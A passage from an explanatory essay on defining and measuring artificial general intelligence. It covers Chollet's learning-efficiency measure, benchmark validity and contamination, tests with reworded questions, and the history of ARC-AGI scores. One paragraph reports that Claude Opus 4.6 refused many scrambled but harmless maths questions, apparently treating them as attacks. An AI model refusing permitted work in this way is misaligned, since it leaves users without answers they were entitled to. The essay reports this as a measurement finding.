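Gurevich concludes that the mathematics inspires Chollet's approach but that the approach does not really rest on it. Chollet's own tests support this conclusion, since they don't calculate the formula. They limit priors by requiring only core knowledge, limit experience by giving few examples, and then score the results. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that his first test did not measure generalization difficulty. His argument that skill can be bought doesn't depend on the formula, so this objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does remove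 the promise of a precise number that would apply to any system and any task.

### Evolution, pre-training and where to start counting

Chollet's comparison may seem to favour people. A child learns to recognise a giraffe from one picture, but the child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If that evolution counts as training data, people may be less efficient learners than they appear.

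Chollet replies that evolution is a low-bandwidth channel. It can pass on only what fits in the genes, and it favours knowledge that stayed useful over very long periods, such as the fact that objects don't vanish. A rough calculation supports him. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, including the instructions for the whole body. The trained settings of a large language model take up hundreds of gigabytes. However much experience shaped the genome, a child can inherit only a small amount of knowledge through it, none of it about tax law or programming.

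Chollet's formula counts the knowledge a system starts with as priors and ignores what it took to produce that knowledge. It therefore doesn't count evolutionary trial and error against people, and by the same rule it shouldn't count a language model's training against the model.

A model's measured efficiency depends on when the count of experience starts, because a model can need a vast amount of text in training and still learn quickly afterwards. If a user invents a word game and gives three examples in a message, a good model can often work out the rule and apply it. It learns from the message without any change to its settings, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Suppose a model and an adult both need ten rounds to master a new card game. If the count starts with the first round, they are equally efficient. If it includes the trillions of words the model was trained on, it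 should also include the adult's decades of experience.

Starting at the first round is more consistent with Chollet's definition, which subtracts prior knowledge only when it is relevant to the task. A model that has read the whole internet could still score highly by learning something truly new from a few examples. Joscha Bach has remarked that an intelligent system shouldn't have to read the internet first, which is therefore a stricter requirement than Chollet's.

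It is hard to establish that the task is new to the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers can have a model generate millions of puzzles similar to a test's public examples, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The model then needs to learn little or nothing during the test, because it has already practised almost everything the test might contain. In the formula, P is high, but outsiders can't measure it without seeing the training data.

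The foundation has also argued that models learn well only when the subject is familiar. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the best systems' reasoning is limited by the knowledge they already have. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says that people, by contrast, can reason without knowing the subject. This contrast is overstated, since people also reason much better about things they know. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games later in 2026 is also evidence against a strict version of the limit on models.

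A model normally loses what it learned in context when the session ends, as GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage suggests. Chollet's measure doesn't capture this weakness, because it scores how efficiently a system acquires a skill and doesn't separately score whether the system retains it.

### When only the result matters

Chollet regards a test of skill as appropriate whenever the task itself is the goal, and objects only to treating the result as a measure of intelligence. A hospital that buys software to find tumours in scans wants to know how many tumours it finds and how many false alarms it raises, and doesn't care whether it learned from 300 scans or 30 million. ARC Prize similarly describes automating most economically valuable work as a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

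Inefficient learning is also less of a handicap for software than for people. Every accountant has to study tax law separately, but a company can train one model and copy it. Suppose training the model costs $50 million and replaces the training of 100,000 people at $20,000 each, or $2 billion. The model would cost less even if it needed ten thousand times as many examples as a person. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) warns that a field devoted to learning efficiency could neglect the accurate systems that society needs now.

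The best reply is that training is useful only when the task stays the same for long enough and there is enough data. When tax law changes overnight, a company enters an unfamiliar market, or a scientist investigates a new disease, there are few examples to train on. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that collecting knowledge of a field and building reliable ways to check a model's answers is expensive, so developers will automate the most profitable fields first. A buyer should therefore look at skill for a single stable task, but has a reason to care about learning efficiency if they can't predict next year's tasks.

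Chen also doubts that learning efficiency matches what people mean by intelligence. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so on this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. The objection is somewhat convincing for languages, which children learn easily. But psychologists generally find that the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles peaks in early adulthood, so children don't have an advantage in everything that Chollet's measure covers.

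Chen also argues that a definition based on efficiency can't rank two students if one learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, and the other starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Chen thinks such a definition assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't, because it adds up all the information that a learner uses to reach a chosen level of skill, *θ*. The evaluator still has to choose *θ*, and the ranking can depend on that choice. The first student will rank higher if *θ* is 80%, and the second may rank higher if it is 99%.

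When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. One candidate is *fluid intelligence*, the psychologists' term for the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, as distinct from *crystallized intelligence*, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated. ARC Prize says that its tests focus on fluid intelligence. This ties Chollet's measure to an ability that psychologists already recognise, but it also suggests that the measure covers only part of what people call intelligence. Gurevich similarly accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that.

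### Adaptability without generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two co-authors agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a list of skills, but they want to drop the idea of general intelligence. They propose that AI research aim instead for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), which is the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills and tasks.

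They argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful sense. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best chess player in history, yet ordinary chess software beats him easily. He seems good at chess only because he is compared with other people, who are bad at it. Bats can navigate by sound far better than people can. In this view, people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive the tasks outside its range.

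Chollet makes much the same point when he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider that phrase a contradiction in terms. They also reject his advice to measure progress against people. They think the comparison is useful early on but can't guide the building of systems that surpass humans. For instance, a program that improves by playing against itself never needs to imitate a human player.

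In December 2025, when LeCun was making this argument in public, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to succeed in every possible environment. They consider the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the first concerns what a brain could learn in principle, not what it can learn in a lifetime.

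The case for specialization rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Given limited energy and computing power, Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that concentrates on protein structure to do better at it than one that must also fold laundry. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, and most of those have no pattern for any method to find. Useful tasks often have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Today's language models use the same training to translate, write programs and prove theorems.

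SAI is also broader than the word "specialization" suggests. Many researchers would call a system a very advanced AGI if it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do. The remaining disagreement is about design, since Goldfeder and colleagues expect a collection of specialised models to work better than a single model for everything. They insist the name still matters, because developers who believe people are general may settle for imitating them.

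Chollet's measure was designed to account for a system's earlier practice on similar tasks, but Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, speed of learning, doesn't. Training can raise that speed just as it can raise skill. A system trained on a thousand board games will probably learn the next one very quickly, and measuring its speed can't show how much of it comes from practice on similar games. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify what makes a task useful, so anyone who wanted to test for SAI would first have to decide which tasks count.

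## Whether a high test score shows general ability

Every definition of AGI by test scores relies on the inference that a system that passes a test has the ability that people who pass it have. Inferring ability from a test score works well for people. For example, someone who passes an advanced French exam can nearly always hold a conversation in French. But the same inference may not hold for machines if, as Chollet argued, developers can give a system skill at a fixed task just by training it enough.

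### How the inference can fail

In 2023 GPT-4 scored above 100, the human average, on an IQ test. Psychologists would normally conclude that a person with that score had at least average intelligence, but few researchers concluded this about GPT-4. Its total of 27% on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues supports their caution. But parts of that battery rely on the same inference from score to ability. For example, a system earns points for induction by solving matrix puzzles, because those puzzles measure induction in people.

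In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) says that inferring general intelligence from a high test score is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. The faulty argument is that a generally intelligent system would pass the test, this system passed it, and so this system is generally intelligent. By the same reasoning, a wet street would prove that it had rained, even if a street-cleaning lorry had just gone past.

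A puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows how two very different methods can earn the same score. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. One program tries every arrangement and finds that none works. Another uses the fact that each domino covers one black and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it. Both programs give the right answer, but the second method also works immediately on a larger board, while the first has to start again and soon becomes too slow to be practical as the board grows.

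Developers can also do much of the thinking before a test begins. In a Bongard problem, a person must work out what six drawings have in common that six others lack. In 2018 the researcher Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images built from 24 basic elements, and simplified the task to choosing which of two pictures belonged with a group of drawings. The network did passably well, but Roitblat attributes most of the intelligence in the result to Kharagorgiev.

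Affirming the consequent is a fallacy only if the conclusion is supposed to be certain. Doctors infer diseases from symptoms, and the inference is reliable when few other conditions cause the same symptoms. Suppose half of all candidates have an ability, and 90% of those who have it pass the test. If only 5% of the others pass, a candidate who passes has a 95% chance of having the ability. If 80% of the others pass because they have practised on nearly identical questions, the chance is only 53%, barely higher than before the test.

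Intelligence tests for people depend on test-takers having had limited practice. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who designed an early test for Paris schools, could not measure intelligence directly, so they looked for skills that tend to go with it. Vocabulary is one such skill, but an English vocabulary test is useless for a child who grew up speaking Spanish. Roitblat considers such tests even less suitable for language models, because developers choose the models' training text. He cites a figure from the College Board, which runs the SAT, that 20 hours of practice raises a student's score by 115 points. A model can train on far more practice material than any student could get through in that time.

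Roitblat concludes that benchmarks cannot help establish whether general intelligence produced a correct answer. This is too strong, because testers can design questions that a system would get wrong if one of the other explanations were true. For example, someone who suspected that the first chessboard program tried every arrangement could give it a much larger board, with too many arrangements to try.

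### Construct validity

In psychology, a test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability its designers say it measures. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has low construct validity, because a student may fail it by misreading the questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, also lowers construct validity, because the model may score highly without having the ability.

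For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, looking for evidence of construct validity. They found that 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

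These figures describe what designers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never defended its validity. The review also covered only papers published up to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, it found specific problems that affect how far a score can be trusted. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

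Construct validity also depends on what people claim the score shows. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that require only basic arithmetic. They judged it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They were less satisfied with claims that it measures logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and the benchmark doesn't separate that from reasoning. Defining AGI by benchmark scores relies on an even stronger claim, that scores on particular tasks are evidence of broad ability.

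One check on construct validity is whether tests of the same ability rank models similarly, and more so than tests of different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that "reasoning" tests often agreed with "knowledge" tests as closely as tests of the same ability agreed with each other. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the ability being tested.

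Some benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. The BBQ test, for example, is meant to detect social prejudice. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

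Desai and colleagues' result for reasoning and knowledge has two possible explanations. Either the tests fail to distinguish two separate abilities, or a general factor like the one Krakauer found raises scores on both. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of such a factor, so they cannot say which is right. In either case, a model's passes on one test of each kind are not two independent pieces of evidence.

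### Fresh and reworded questions

If a model scores high because its training data included the questions, its score should fall when testers change them. In 2024 two groups tested this with GSM8K.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and took care to match the difficulty of the original benchmark. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 original problems and 4.4 new ones.

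Scores fell by up to 8% from GSM8K to the new problems in GSM1k, though the leading models did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word also tended to have larger falls, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. But these models could still solve new problems. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k and still solved more than half of it.

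Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate experiment, adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that a few of the apples were small, reduced accuracy by as much as 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

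The evidence from the changed names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. A model that solves 80 out of 100 questions could score up to about eight points higher or lower on another 100 by chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for chance and for the similarity between variants of the same question. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Długosz and colleagues argue that an arithmetic mistake shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning.

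Their study doesn't rule out a weakness in the other 12 models, because a real drop in score can be too small to detect with 100 original questions. It also doesn't address the experiment with irrelevant clauses, and it covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Researchers have since applied the same idea to newer models and other kinds of changes. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote 130 contest problems with new stories and variable names but the same numbers. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in several ways, including paraphrasing. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) distorted the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing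 the word order or mixing two problems together, and usually told the models how to undo the distortion.

| Study | Change | Fall in the strongest models | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | New problems | Little or none | 8% |
| Kirtane and colleagues, 2025 | New story and variables | GPT-5: 0.8 points; Gemini 2.5 Pro: none | 11.5 points |
| Golsefid, 2026 | Paraphrase | o4-mini: 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
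| Golikov and colleagues, 2026 | Distorted text | GPT-5.4: 3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 8% | 54% |

A drop in score in these experiments doesn't always mean that a model reasoned badly. Kirtane and colleagues give an example in which the original problem concerns two dog walkers with 16 and 12 dogs, and some dogs may pass from one walker to the other. The answer is 5. In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give some signed copies to Alice. The expected answer is still 5. But under a literal reading, Bob's signed copies don't add to Alice's first editions, so the answer is 8. A model that reads the question carefully could therefore answer 8 and be marked wrong.

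Scrambling the letters also makes a question hard to read before any mathematics begins, because language models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long. The scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by an average of 52%, which Golikov and colleagues found was because it refused to answer many of the questions. They suspect that its safety training led it to treat the scrambled text as an attack.

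Rewording questions now lowers the strongest models' scores by about a point or less in some tests, but the drops were already small in 2024. Models have improved more clearly at ignoring irrelevant information. In 2024, adding an irrelevant clause substantially lowered the scores of all the leading models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. When Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 questions, o4-mini lost just over one point and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nothing, though GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%. The comparison is rough because the two studies added different material. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half of 2026.

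Golsefid also found a weakness that persisted in better models. Some of the changed questions had an impossible premise, such as a farmer selling more eggs than she had. The models should have pointed this out, but three of the four did so only 7–8% of the time and usually calculated an answer instead. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the same instructions the models recognised over 90% of the questions that left out essential information.

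Together, the experiments are strong evidence that leading models do more than recite stored answers, but weaker evidence of general ability. A reworded school problem is a new case of a familiar task, so solving it shows only what Chollet calls local generalization.

### The case that performance is enough

Experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same performance. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said AGI might never happen and another said it already had. People who hold the second view can point out that performance is the only evidence we have of other people's intelligence.

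Turing made this argument in 1950. A critic might insist that a machine doesn't really think, whatever it says, because nobody can observe its thoughts. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, yet people politely assume that others think. He saw no reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft judged an early version of GPT-4 by its performance on tasks, many of which they invented because the model might have memorised answers to published ones. For example, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested spreading the eggs out in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top. They concluded that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI, but also reported that it planned poorly and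 couldn't learn from experience.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego went further in a 2026 comment in Nature, arguing that current language models already are AGI. According to Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence as strong performance across many domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, because no individual person meets all of those standards.

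They assess the evidence in three tiers:

- *Turing-test level* requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one experiment at their university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- *Expert level* requires gold-medal results in olympiads, problem solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- *Superhuman level* requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

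They conclude that the best models meet the first two, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly everyone. They answer other objections by comparing models with people. They respond to the objection that models state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories. They also argue that a model can be intelligent without a body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought this made him less intelligent.

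Johnson reports that they also count "instant learning" among the demands that exceed what anyone expects of a person. This doesn't answer Chollet, who asks only that a machine learn about as efficiently as people do. Their comparison with people also leaves out that employers usually judge a new employee's intelligence partly by how quickly they pick up an unfamiliar job. Someone can therefore accept Turing's argument that performance is the only evidence and still insist that learning is one of the performances to test.

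Good performance on many different tests is stronger evidence of general ability than good performance on one, because a trick that works on one test may not work on others. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a stored list. Such a list is logically possible but would be too large to build. If each of 100 words in a conversation had only ten sensible alternatives, the list would need 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that can handle so many conversations must have found patterns that apply beyond its training examples.

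The value of testing broadly also depends on how independent the tests are. Suppose a system without general ability has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in 1,000. If the same training data prepares it for every test, its chance of passing all ten may be close to 50%. Desai and colleagues found overlap between benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about high scores across many of them. Tasks that the developers did not anticipate are better evidence, because nobody can have prepared a system specifically for them.

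Critics also object that the comparison with people is uneven. They argue that we know how language models work because engineers built them to predict the next word, whereas nobody designed the human mind. But knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't reveal what methods it learned. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, yet some of those brains can also do algebra. Johnson quotes Bergen as saying that researchers don't understand why their methods succeeded. This ignorance weakens the critics' claim that models cannot be reasoning, but it also leaves the San Diego researchers without direct evidence that models reason.

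### Proofs of open problems

The mathematical problems that AI systems solved in autumn 2026 are stronger evidence of general ability than any benchmark score. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations solved a problem nobody had solved before, so the answer could not have been in the training data.

This challenges Roitblat's 2025 claim that models could report solutions people had already published but could not solve "insight problems" with no known answer. Insight problems, like the one about the dominoes, require a new way of looking at the question. Human mathematicians build most proofs from known techniques, and choosing and combining them is a large part of the work. This weakens the possible reply that the systems combined known techniques and needed no new insight.

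Mathematics is unusually suitable for AI because a computer can check a formal proof with near certainty. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it for each correct solution. They can also let it make many attempts at an open problem and keep one that works. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one correct proof in 50,000 independent attempts is more than 99%. A lawyer or manager who used an equally unreliable system would have no automatic way to find a good answer among thousands of bad ones.

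Checking can't be the whole explanation, because a checker only selects from the proofs a system produces. A program that strung symbols together at random would have practically no chance of producing a long proof, however many times it tried. A system must already be very good at mathematics to have even one chance in 10,000 of producing one. Mathematicians also throw away many failed attempts.

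The proofs therefore show great depth in one field but provide less evidence of breadth. Models still give inconsistent answers to the everyday questions in Humanity's First Exam. People can be uneven too, and a brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at running a shop. But under a threshold definition that requires competence across most of human mental life, achievement in mathematics can't substitute for the rest.

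A proof also reveals little about how efficiently a system learns. One way to test this would be to give the system a short textbook on a newly invented branch of mathematics and compare its progress with that of good students. If it needed millions of worked examples before it could prove anything, it would fall far short of Chollet's standard, even though it had solved problems that no human mathematician could. If it mastered the subject from the textbook, that would suggest its earlier training had taught it how to learn mathematics, rather than mainly supplying it with answers.

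## ARC-AGI-1 and 2: a score threshold on unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet published his theory of intelligence in 2019 along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles are about coloured squares, so nobody needs language or factual knowledge to solve them. A harder version in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. By December 2026, the best AI systems scored above 90% on both.

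### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a public puzzle that uses black grids with a few single coloured cells. In the second grid of each pair, every red cell has a yellow cell added at each of its four corners, and every blue cell has an orange cell added above, below, to the left and to the right. The solver then gets a new grid with red and blue cells in other places and has to add the yellow and orange ones. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, because there are 10^81 ways to colour a nine-by-nine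 grid.

A single pair would leave the rule ambiguous. Someone who saw only one red cell, near the top of the grid, might think the yellow corners depended on its position rather than its colour. A second pair with a red cell near the bottom rules this out. But three pairs are far too few to train a neural network in the usual way, which involves finding statistical patterns in thousands of examples.

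Every puzzle also has its own rule. A system that has memorised the rule about corners and crosses can't use it on the next puzzle, which might involve completing a symmetrical pattern or moving shapes until they touch a wall. The small number of examples and the new rule in each puzzle limit the experience a system can draw on, as Chollet's theory requires.

ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles, 100 private ones and 100 "semi-private" ones. The private set never leaves the contest's computers, but the organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on the companies' own computers. The companies therefore receive those puzzles, and some could leak into later training data.

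Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the two may not have been typical. It cites an independent study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, the harder half of the public set.

### Early contests

In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. Its author wrote a library of simple grid operations, and the program tried combinations of them until one turned every example input grid into its output grid. This method soon runs out of time as the number of steps grows, because 100 operations allow a million sequences of three steps but ten billion sequences of five.

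Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% on the public evaluation puzzles and GPT-4o scoring 5% on the semi-private set in 2024. By then, the best contest score had risen only to 33%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that AI systems had been memorising ever more data without becoming more general.

However, Chollet and colleagues report that the 2020 entries, combined, could solve 49% of the private puzzles, so simple trial and error could solve nearly half of the test. A system could therefore score 40% without having whatever the low-scoring language models lacked.

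The 2024 contest offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Each entry ran without internet access on one graphics chip for up to 12 hours, using about $10 of computing, or ten cents per puzzle. No team reached 85%. The ARChitects won with 53.5%, while MindsAI scored 55.5% but forfeited its prize by keeping its code secret.

Both teams used *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's parameters during the test. The system makes extra training pairs from the puzzle's own pairs, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trains on them before answering. This in effect creates a slightly different model for each puzzle. No language model that predicted the answer grid directly had scored above 11% without this step.

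### The o3 result

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported the scores of a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples and 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. Both costs are ARC Prize's later estimates, based on the prices of a related model. A person would solve the puzzles for about $5 each.

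The higher score passed the 85% mark but couldn't win the prize, which required open-source code that ran offline within the contest's limits.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He compared an ordinary language model to a library of millions of small programs learned from text. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits, and it fails if none does. Chollet thought that o3 instead assembled a new program for each puzzle by searching through many possible chains of thought. He presented this as speculation, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o3 worked, but he was confident that a larger GPT-4 could not have achieved the same scores.

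He also wrote that o3 was not an AGI. Even with the larger computing budget, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find easy. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person to score over 95% without training. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Chollet had a consistent reason not to treat a score of 85% as proof of AGI. ARC Prize described the test as a research tool and "not an acid test for AGI", and said it had repeated this dozens of times that year. The puzzles test whether a system can infer a rule from examples it is given. They don't test whether it can remember the rule a week later or decide what to investigate. A system that fails the test can be ruled out as AGI, but one that passes may still lack these other abilities.

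The analogy is imperfect, because 85% isn't clearly a minimum for general intelligence either. The people in the online study averaged 64%, so many of them would have scored below the threshold. It makes more sense as a difficult target for a contest than as a boundary between general and narrow intelligence.

OpenAI had also trained the preview model on 75% of the 400 public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the organisers publish these puzzles for training. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't determine how much of the score depended on the puzzles.

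### ARC-AGI-2

The designers had begun work on a successor in 2021. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), one of their aims was to leave out puzzles that brute force could solve. The new puzzles often require several rules in sequence, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the grid. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

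The designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training, and kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. They could therefore state that people can solve 100% of the evaluation puzzles, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. Suppose ten people try each puzzle and each person has a 60% chance of solving it. More than 99% of the puzzles would then have at least two solvers, although the average score would be 60%.

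For 2025, the organisers raised the prize to $700,000 and required 85% at about $2.50 per puzzle. The winning team, NVIDIA's NVARC, reached 24.03% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models did better on the semi-private set, where they could use the internet and more computing power. ARC Prize (2025) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first among them, at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then wrote a harness that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers repeatedly, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle.

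Within a year these scores were out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, with ten releases between June and November 2026 all scoring 98.5%.

The organisers released the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

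Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the $275,000 Grand Prize went to the best written account of an open-source solution and no longer depended on reaching 85%. ARC Prize (2026) had guaranteed in March that someone would receive it. Reaching 85% unlocked a separate $150,000 bonus, which the four teams shared.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
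| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | About 20% | |
| November 2024 | The ARChitects | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | At most $0.10 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
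| December 2026 | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | |

### Training on generated puzzles

A private set prevents a system from memorising the answers, but developers can still prepare it for the format. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model generates millions of similar puzzles and practises on them. The model then trains on the written reasoning that led to correct answers, and developers can repeat the cycle with each improved version. The method suits ARC-AGI because a computer can check whether a proposed rule reproduces the example grids, whereas an essay question would need a human marker or another model that might make mistakes.

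This preparation can work even though no two puzzles share a rule, because the rules are built from the same ideas, such as symmetry, counting and containment. Suppose there were 50 such ideas and each puzzle combined three of them. That would allow 19,600 combinations, so a million generated puzzles could include about 50 examples of each. A private puzzle would still be new, but the system would have practised its combination of ideas many times. If each puzzle combined five ideas, there would be about 2.1 million combinations, and a million puzzles would cover less than half. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are more complex, so preparing for them is harder, but a developer can respond by generating more puzzles.

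Contest entrants did this openly. In 2024 they could use a public collection of 400,000 extra puzzles and a program that generated endless variants of the 400 training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* says NVARC's winning entry also relied heavily on generated data.

Commercial developers disclose much less, so the evidence about them is indirect. When ARC Prize tests a language model, it sends the grids as rows of numbers. The prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stands for which colour. Yet during one test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". These are the colours that ARC-AGI uses for 3 and 6. Even a model that knew the ten colours, but not their numbers, would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

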